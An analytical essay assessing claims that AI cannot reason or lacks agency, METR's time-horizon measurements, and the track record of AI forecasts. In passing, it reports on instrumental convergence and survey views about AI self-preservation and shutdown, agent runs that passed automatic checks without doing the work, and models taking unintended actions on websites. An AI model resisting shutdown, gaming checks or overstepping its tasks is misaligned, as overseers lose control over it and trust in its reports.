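Lawrence Chan of METR gave a more serious reply in *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025). Chan pointed out that researchers had reported fundamental limits of neural networks many times before, and that larger models had since overcome many of the failures. Chan also objected to treating real reasoning and mere memory as the only options. People catch a ball using rules of thumb rather than by solving equations, and nobody concludes that they can't catch. Chan thought that a model shows good judgement when it declines to write out the 32,767 moves of a Tower of Hanoi puzzle and offers a program instead.

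### What the newspapers made of it

Discussing the Apple paper in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus wrote that it was "truly embarrassing" that LLMs could not reliably solve the Tower of Hanoi, and that the chances of models like Claude or o3 reaching AGI "seem truly remote". He acknowledged the argument's main weakness, that many people also make mistakes with eight disks, and answered that AGI ought to combine human flexibility with the reliability of a computer. That is a reasonable standard for AGI, but failing it does not show that a system cannot reason, since a system that reasoned about as dependably as a person would also fail.

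Marcus's post had more than 150,000 readers, according to *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, his answer to critics. The Guardian published an adaptation, *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do*, which opens by saying that Apple had all but destroyed the notion that LLMs "are able to reason reliably". The word "reliably" makes that claim defensible, but the headline leaves out the qualifications in the original post, where the seven-year-old was bright, patient and practised, and Marcus suggested starting with just a few disks. Nobody had shown that children can do 255 moves without an error. Apple had not tested any people, and did not reply when VentureBeat asked about this.

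Social media posts dropped the qualifications. VentureBeat quotes a widely shared post in which Ruben Hassid, who sells a tool for writing LinkedIn posts, claimed that "Apple just proved" that these models "don't actually reason at all". VentureBeat itself wrote that the Apple results suggested reasoning models were not a viable path to AGI. Shojaee and colleagues mentioned more general AI only to note that other researchers saw the models as a step towards it.

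The revised version of Apple's "The Illusion of Thinking" is also more careful than the first. The original conclusion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate "The Illusion of Thinking" in reasoning models* (2025), was that accuracy collapsed "to zero", which the revision changed to "near-zero". The title, which probably mattered more, stayed the same. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the paper got "way more attention than it warranted" because its title appealed to people who already considered LLMs overhyped junk.

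### From the Olympiad to open problems

In July 2025, about six weeks after the Apple paper, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Each solved five of the six problems, working in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit. Both were reasoning models, the kind that Shojaee and colleagues had suspected of running into a barrier. A year later two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their systems had earned full marks on the 2026 contest, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (2026).

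Olympiad problems have known solutions, even if the models have never seen them, but in 2026 AI also solved problems that had none. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check and very unlikely to be found by trying possibilities one after another.

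In November mathematicians obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers, with the help of AI. On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether certain operations on an infinite-dimensional space must leave some smaller part of it in place, and Claude constructed one that does not. A formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, 2026). On 4 December OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. These results came sooner than most forecasters had expected.

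### Method, reliability and definition

Read as a claim about the method, "AI cannot reason" has failed. Mirzadeh and colleagues defined logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a "novel" goal, and they stressed novelty because it rules out memory. No model could have remembered the answer to an open problem. Chomsky's version also fails by its own criteria, since a disproof establishes that something is not the case, and a proof can establish that something could not be the case. His claim covers the systems of 2026 even if developers have since changed the method, because he wrote about machine learning in general and these systems are machine learning programs.

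Marcus has a better defence, because a model that uses a proof checker or writes and runs its own code combines a neural network with symbolic tools, roughly as he had recommended. But the Olympiad systems of 2025 worked without such tools, so some hard reasoning does not require them. Kambhampati's claim about ordinary language models has not been refuted, although it matters less now that the leading developers train their models to reason.

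If reasoning is judged by performance on tasks, the sceptics were right that AI systems reasoned unevenly. Tests in 2024 and 2025 showed this, and Marcus was justified in warning companies that a model that solves an easy version of a problem may fail on a harder one. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* still described systems that won Olympiad medals but miscounted the objects in a picture. These findings don't establish, however, that a model from late 2026 would still make the mistake of subtracting the small kiwis.

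The mathematical results do not show that the unevenness has gone. A model that finds a proof in only one of every hundred independent attempts will almost certainly find it within 500, and a proof checker can discard the failures. A model with that success rate would be useless to a hospital that needs the right answer the first time and has no way to check it. Kambhampati's pairing of a model with a checker also relies on discarding failures, so it works only where somebody can build the checker.

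If "AI cannot reason" is read as a claim about the definition of reasoning, it is as unsettled as it was in 2022. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but held that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. A correct proof can leave its readers with no better understanding, so a list of solved problems will not answer their objection. Whether the AI itself understands anything is an even harder question.

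Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, tried to dissolve that question by defining language as everything people say and write, governed mainly by how often they use each word and pattern. On this view, a model that has mastered the patterns has mastered the language. He adds that we use calculators even though they don't know what "1 + 2" truly means. Chomsky's definition leads to the opposite answer, also without testing any model. He takes language to be a system of rules that humans are born ready to acquire, so on his view a model that learned from text has at best an imitation of it.

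## "AI lacks agency" against the evidence

Like the claim about reasoning, the claim that AI lacks agency has more than one meaning. The philosophical claim is that AI has no intentions or goals of its own, and the practical claim is that it cannot carry out a long task unaided. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A paralysed patient may have strong intentions and be unable to act on them, while an autopilot can fly a plane across an ocean without having any intentions.

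The industry's use of the word "agent" makes it easy to confuse being able to act with wanting something. Developers call a language model an "agent" once they have connected it to tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, that let it act as well as answer. They can use the word this way without believing that the program wants anything.

### Agency without intentions

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale University, makes probably the strongest version of the philosophical claim, because his argument doesn't depend on AI failing at anything. He would not say that AI lacks agency, though. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) argues that it has a thin kind. In earlier work, Floridi and Jeff Sanders set three conditions for being an agent, which many programs meet: a system must interact with its surroundings, be able to change its own state without an outside prompt, and be able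 to change the rules for doing so. On Floridi's view, these programs still lack understanding, mental states and intentions. A dishwasher cleans plates well without knowing what a plate is, partly because engineers built a box in which its simple method works. Likewise, on this view, an AI system's success at a hard job is no evidence that it wants to succeed, and any goals it pursues come from the people who trained and instructed it.

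The best-known reply comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued long before ChatGPT that a system has goals, in the sense that matters, if we can reliably predict its behavior by assuming it has them. For example, the best way to beat a chess program is to assume that it wants to win and will notice obvious threats, since working out its next move from its code would take far too long. In Dennett's view, it makes no difference that programmers supplied the goals, because evolution and our parents supplied many of ours. Critics object that the same reasoning gives goals to a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at 20 degrees. Dennett accepted this and held that thermostats and people differ in degree.

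The philosophical claim depends on whether having an intention requires something more than behaving as though one had it, such as conscious experience. Nobody has a test for that, so the claim is as open as it was in 2023. It also has few practical consequences. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, and the owners of those sites had the same problem whether or not the models wanted anything.

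### From "no goals" to "no danger"

Public statements often start from the philosophical claim and end in a practical conclusion. For example, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI. One respondent answered that language models "are non-agential and have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Floridi would agree about the motivations. But the respondent offered this as a reason to doubt a catastrophe, and a system can do enormous damage without a motive, as faulty software in a power station could.

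People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake, treating a system that acts alone as if it had a will. In the same survey, 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would "spontaneously emerge" in sufficiently advanced AI. The usual argument doesn't assume an inner urge, though the word "drives" suggests one. An AI can't finish a task after somebody switches it off, so avoiding shutdown helps it with almost any task. Specialists call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones. Only 21 percent of Field's respondents knew the term well or fairly well.

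| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37 percent | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35 percent | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 51 percent | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

The last three columns give average answers on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

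Field concluded that experts cluster into two viewpoints, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that an off switch would be enough. The tendency is real but loose. Field linked two statements if their correlation was above 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Of those surveyed, 37 percent expected AIs to remain tools and 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 percent of the sample held both views. Saying that experts are divided into two camps would therefore overstate the result.

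The survey also cannot show how many experts hold the philosophical claim. A respondent who agreed that future AIs will be "tools without their own goals or drives" may have meant that AIs will have no will, or only that they will follow instructions. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about one in ten answered. Most of the ten or so safety researchers who responded came from a fellowship programme he was taking part in.

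Of the respondents who knew about instrumental convergence, 29 percent expected AI to be a mere tool, compared with 41 percent of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. It is equally possible that people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers. Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of which warned about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This is some evidence against his explanation, although respondents could learn only a little from one passage.

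### How METR measures a time horizon

The practical claim is easier to test. The most widely quoted measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the model completes with 50% success.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the length of a task. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, the square root of one times four. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

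An AI agent then attempts every task six times. Staff look for runs in which it satisfied the automatic check without doing the work, and correct the scores. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes:

P(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 ÷ 2, or 50 percent.

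For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the 50 percent point was 2 hours 17 minutes. LessWrong user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that the 80 percent point was only 25 minutes. Those two points imply a *β* of about 0.81, from which the rest of the curve can be calculated.

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success on the curve |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94 percent |
| 25 minutes | 80 percent |
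| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50 percent |
| 8 hours | 26 percent |
| 40 hours | 9 percent |

A writer in 2025 could have truthfully reported that AI could do two-hour tasks, or that it could do only 25-minute ones if the required success rate was 80 percent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives half an hour as the length of tasks that agents "reliably" complete, which is much closer to the 80 percent figure. Extrapolating the same curve to 99 percent reliability gives a horizon of about half a minute. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

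A 50 percent success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which tasks are in the first group can rely on the model for those.

METR explains that the horizon measures how hard a task is, and that agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. The most common misunderstanding is that the horizon measures how long an AI can work by itself. Even specialists blur this distinction. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, an essay on his interviews with AI researchers, Field (2026) wrote that the benchmark measures how much independent work an AI system can sustain.

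### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

| METR's result | Model | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 50 minutes |
| April 2025 | o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on a harder set of tasks | up to 27 hours |

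The increase from 50 minutes to 27 hours is a factor of 32, or five doublings in 20 months. That is one doubling every four months, compared with an average of one every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. In their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months.

The later figures are less certain than the earlier ones because METR had few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, which raised the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, warned in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) against taking the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, because its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was labelling all measurements above 16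 hours unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from a new collection with much longer and more open-ended tasks, so the last row of the table is not strictly comparable with the others.

Even the low end of these estimates refutes the broadest practical claim, that programs trained to predict text could never act in the world for long. Developers now also train models by rewarding success on tasks, but the systems are still language models.

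### Karpathy's "decade of agents"

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. In October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this would be the "decade of agents", not the year of agents. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern. He said nobody used agents in that role because "they just don't work". In his view, they were not intelligent enough, could not operate a computer properly and did not remember what people told them. He expected these problems to take about ten years to solve.

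Tests from those months do not contradict him. Two months earlier, METR had measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and two months later it measured 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a figure METR's David Rein explains in episode 47 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2026). But METR compares agents with a freelancer who has never seen the project. An employee learns about the project over months, and memory was one of the abilities Karpathy said was missing. He also was not claiming that agents were useless. He wrote soon afterwards that his timelines were pessimistic only by the standards of San Francisco's AI enthusiasts, and optimistic compared with the views of people who deny that AI is progressing.

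A year later, the evidence about employee-like agents is mixed. Karpathy has built a system in which an agent changes some code, trains a model with it, decides whether to keep the change and starts again, as Field reported in August 2026. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Karpathy's intern would need to learn on the job, so his milestone is not the same as OpenAI's.

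The closest thing to a test of Karpathy's standard came in November 2026 from the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest public models by Epoch's overall index. Karpathy was therefore right that 2025 would not be the year AI replaced employees. He may still be wrong about the decade, since nine years of it remain and agents have improved very fast in the first.

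### Objections to the measure

Each tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans may not add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This weakens comparisons with the earliest models but hardly affects the rise since March 2025, which began at about 50 minutes, where METR's assumption fits better.

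The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for people who failed at a task and for tasks that nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27 hours anywhere between about 12 and 62. Counting the failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47 percent, so METR may be understating what the agents it tests can do. The reanalysis could not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

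The most serious objection is that METR's original tasks were much tidier than most work, with complete instructions and results that a program could check. METR itself has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their scores drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked beyond software to subjects such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR now expects horizons across all paid work to span several orders of magnitude.

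OpenAI's own figures suggest how much tidiness matters. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported for TechRadar that, by OpenAI's count, agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That implies a 50 percent horizon of under four hours in the company's daily work, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The article's page also presents the same results under contrasting titles, one about agents that "stumble on core software engineering" and another about agents that finish 46 percent of multi-hour research tasks "without human help".

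In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam calculated a far larger gap. He put the leading models' horizon at 80 percent reliability at 26.7 hours, 133 times longer than the roughly 12 minutes OpenAI had observed internally. However, METR never measured the 26.7 hours. Naam used an extrapolation from Epoch's general index of AI ability, which may account for part of the gap. Researchers also give agents some tasks that no person could finish in the expected time, or at all, and each of those lowers the internal figure. Naam is right that "27 hours" does not describe how agents perform in ordinary work at an AI company. But in the internal data, agents also completed nearly half of a set of tasks that each take a skilled person a morning, so it is hard to say that they lack agency in the practical sense.

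METR's November 2026 update added tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a program can check each answer, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

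### The view inside the companies

Researchers had expected this weakness. When Field and two colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, 15 distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and they often expected AI to be worse at deciding. One PhD student thought current language models would not produce "paradigm shifting ideas", partly because even experts cannot recognise such ideas in advance. AI has since settled famous questions in mathematics, but those results are easier to recognise because mathematicians can check a proof as soon as they have it.

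The interviewees disagreed about how hard the rest of the path would be. Of the 21 who gave a clear answer, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Most of those at the leading companies saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles requiring a conceptual breakthrough. One company researcher thought a 40-hour time horizon might be five doublings away. METR's figures imply about three and a half doublings since GPT-5, which it measured just before the interviews.

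The interviewees attributed the split to believers being more likely to join the companies, staff seeing the progress for themselves, and companies having investors to impress. Similar reasons could explain the gap between Anthropic's staff and the public. Academics face pressures too. A professor said that "skepticism is like a cultural thing in academia", and another academic feared that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion there would look like a crackpot. The four interviewees who had left leading companies had seen the progress from inside but no longer had the same incentives. Their views were mixed, which is some evidence that closeness to the technology is not the whole explanation, but four people are too few to settle the question.

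Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used Claude to sort the transcripts into positions. They do not claim to have measured a consensus. In Field's earlier survey, people from industry were the most likely to expect AI to remain a tool, whereas in the interviews, researchers at the leading companies were the most likely to see a clear path to AI that does their own jobs. "Industry" in the survey included any engineer or researcher at a company, while the company category in the interviews covered only five firms. Reports that "industry experts" see AI as a tool and that they expect it to work autonomously could therefore both be accurate.

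So far the company researchers have been closer to the truth about how long a task AI can carry out, while the academics have been closer about whether it can choose a good task. METR's test of AI's ability to choose tasks is still small and depends on the judgement of a few METR staff.

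## How often claims and forecasts about AI proved wrong

Evidence has overturned parts of two famous claims, that AI cannot reason and that it lacks agency. These cases do not show how often experts are wrong about AI, because people remember failed predictions far better than correct ones. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 dated statements that AI will not do some task within five years, 900 turn out right and 100 wrong. If commentators later recall 60 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones, a reader who collects their examples will conclude that 75 percent of such statements fail, when the true figure is 10 percent.

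Remembered successes mislead in the same way. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, described the coming five years in an essay called "What 2026 Looks Like". He evaluates it himself in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. The essay may well deserve its good reputation, but many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and magazines don't revisit those who guessed badly and never became well known.

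### What a fair count requires

A fair count of wrong claims and forecasts starts from a list fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. Each claim on the list needs a date and a rule for deciding whether it came true.

Many public claims about AI give no date for what they predict. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post, quotes Marcus's Twitter profile, which said he had "Warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out". The post's writer agreed that scaling will run out eventually, but thought it clearly hadn't yet. Marcus's claim can't be shown to be wrong because it gives no date by which scaling would run out.

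Other claims have a date but cannot be tested. *2025 in AI predictions*, a catalogue of public statements, includes Anthony Aguirre's warning that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines. It is hard to think of an event that would have refuted this. The same catalogue includes the journalist Kevin Roose's prediction that one or more companies would claim, probably in 2026 or 2027, to have built AGI. This is easier to judge because public records would show whether a company had made the claim, even if they could not settle whether it was true.

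The type of claim also affects when it can be settled. "AI will never write a good novel" could be proved wrong at any time but can never be confirmed, so a list of such claims will contain only failures and open cases. "AI will do this by 2025" is settled by the end of 2025 at the latest, while "AGI is a decade away" may stay open until the 2030s. Anyone who scores a mixed list today will therefore mostly be judging the people who gave the earliest dates.

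### Scorecards

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the best public scorecard of predictions fixed in advance. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them as hits, partial hits or misses. The team never edits the original wording and publishes a reason for every grade. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the team counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses.

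The success rate is 48 percent if only full hits count, 57 percent if partial hits count as half, and 67 percent if they count in full. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits and five partial hits, so the rate for that year ranges from 20 to 70 percent. The team grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

A rate of 48 percent could be excellent or poor, depending on how hard the predictions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive. Forecasters can be compared only on the same questions, and nobody else answered these. The State of AI team says it deliberately picks unlikely events, such as a particular benchmark being beaten within the year.

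With half credit for partial hits, the team's predictions scored 75 percent on industry and 63 percent on research, but only 38 percent on investment and on geopolitics. The last two categories had only four predictions each, so changing one miss to a hit would have raised either score from 38 to 63 percent. The team thinks its misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend over a billion dollars training a single model within a year. It counted this as a miss, but somebody later did spend that much.

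AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) applies clear rules to a very different sample, the "loudest" public predictions about AI. It writes down what would count as success for each prediction and has two AI models check the verdict. By 4 September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven predictions and counted one as correct. This 20 percent rate applies to predictions that attracted attention for being bold. The unsettled predictions include LeCun's that human-level AI is a decade away and Demis Hassabis's that AGI will take five to ten years.

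The one hit is also debatable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, bet the researcher Paul Christiano that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. He won, but the bet shows only that he thought gold was more likely than Christiano did. He could have thought it improbable and still made a good bet.

The AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks predictions by chosen individuals, with 22 each for the researchers Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner and 12 for Ajeya Cotra. This avoids picking only the memorable predictions, as long as the compiler includes everything each person predicted.

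A forecaster's measured accuracy can depend heavily on who does the judging. Admirers of the inventor Ray Kurzweil credit him with 86 percent accuracy, while the programmer Dan Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, put it at 7 percent. *Assessing Kurzweil*, a separate evaluation, found that slightly more than a tenth of his predictions could not be judged true or false. It called him an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". It considered him acceptable because his predictions were not simple yes-or-no guesses, so even 30 percent accuracy would be much better than chance.

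### Two sceptics

Two well-known AI sceptics have had their records scored, with opposite results. davegoldblatt's *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT judged each claim against the evidence as of 2 March 2026, and their verdicts were then reconciled. Among the claims that the evidence could settle, Marcus was right more often than wrong, and his specific, technical claims held up best.

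davegoldblatt's *Marcus AI Claims Dataset* is broad enough to avoid counting only the failures people remember, but it isn't a list of forecasts. A claim that a particular model makes up references can be tested, but the result doesn't show whether the next model will too. A critic who repeats one correct complaint in forty posts may also be credited with forty correct claims unless the scorers remove the repeats. Commenters on Hacker News objected that no person had verified the scores.

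The other sceptic is Ed Zitron, a writer who argues that the AI industry is close to collapse. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that favoured neither right nor wrong ones. Luu then read the posts, corrected ChatGPT's misreadings and dropped unfalsifiable predictions, such as one that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. A Reddit list had quoted only the collapse and counted the prediction as wrong.

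Luu found the remaining predictions generally wrong, and the reasoning behind them wrong too. Zitron had called Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", but Gemini reached 750 million. In November 2024 he described Meta as "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22 percent in 2025. Besides these business predictions, Zitron repeatedly said that language models could not improve much further, and Luu counts that as wrong too.

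A writer could cite the Marcus dataset to argue that sceptics are usually right, or Luu to argue the opposite, but neither source describes sceptics as a group.

### The 2022 tournament

Forecasts made to be scored are better evidence, because the organisers choose the questions before they know the answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a 172-question tournament with 169 superforecasters and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology and climate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports on the first 38 questions to be settled.

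Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The figures below are the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems | 9.3 percent | 21.4 percent |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects | 7.2 percent | 25 percent |
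| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1 percent | 43.5 percent |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3 percent | 8.6 percent |
| Average | 9.7 percent | 24.6 percent |

If the first three rows give the forecast chance of a score at least as high as the actual one, an unbiased forecaster would average about 50 percent over many such questions. The specialists averaged 30 percent and the superforecasters 12 percent.

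The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in two climate technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost between $3.50 and $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median specialist expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed 0.01 million.

### A Brier score for one gold medal

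The Olympiad question has a yes-or-no answer, so its Brier scores are easy to work out. The outcome counts as 1, because AI did win gold:

superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

specialists: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Lower scores are better, so the specialists did better, but both groups did badly. A guess of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. Someone who gives every AI breakthrough a probability of 100 percent would have scored a perfect 0, so one event is not enough to rank forecasters.

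If no AI had won gold by 2025, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the specialists 0.0074, so the superforecasters would have won by about 0.007. The specialists actually won by 0.119, roughly 17 times as much. If both groups gave these same forecasts on many similar questions, the specialists would finish ahead only if more than about one in 18 of the events happened. One gold medal is not enough to tell whether the true frequency is above or below one in 18.

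The other three AI questions in the table don't settle it either. They favour the specialists, but the same series of improved language models decided all three, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own field were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of all participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, but no better than continuing the trend.

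The institute also found no link between accuracy on these questions and opinions about long-term dangers. So the superforecasters' poor predictions of AI benchmarks don't refute their low estimate of the risk of human extinction, and accurate predictions wouldn't have supported it.

Forecasts are also only comparable if they were made at the same time. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 21 people answered *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024), and their median answer was December 2025. This looks far better than the tournament's 2.3 percent, but the question opened two years after the tournament, when forecasters knew more about what language models could do. Its condition was also slightly harder to meet, since the model had to be available to the public.

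### Milestones that arrived early

In principle, ESPAI's forecasts for particular tasks can also be checked. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), researchers expected AI to need years to write a high school history essay, or to answer easily searchable questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months of the survey.

These two examples are easy to remember because the misses were so clear. ESPAI has dozens of tasks, and there is no agreed test for when a machine has done each one, so a success rate for the whole list would depend on who judged it.

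Forecasts about mathematics missed by more, and the outcome is clearer. Todd reports that the median respondent in ESPAI's 2024 survey did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind until about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, about 28 years before the median date. Todd had given such a result only a 7 percent chance by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in July 2025, though Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy" at the time.

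*The AI Risk Spectrum* also describes forecasting contests run by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. In the first contest, in 2021, forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU that AI soon passed, and the forecasts in a follow-up for 2023 were also too low. AI experts were even further off. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, the specialists came closer than the superforecasters on the AI questions.

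### The survey for 2025

People who expected rapid progress made much more accurate forecasts. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest (2025), a website that explains developments in AI, asked its followers to predict a set of indicators for the end of 2025. Epoch AI scored the 421 participants' answers. Most participants had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

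| Indicator for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, security competitions | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
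| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 2 percent | about 0.6 percent |

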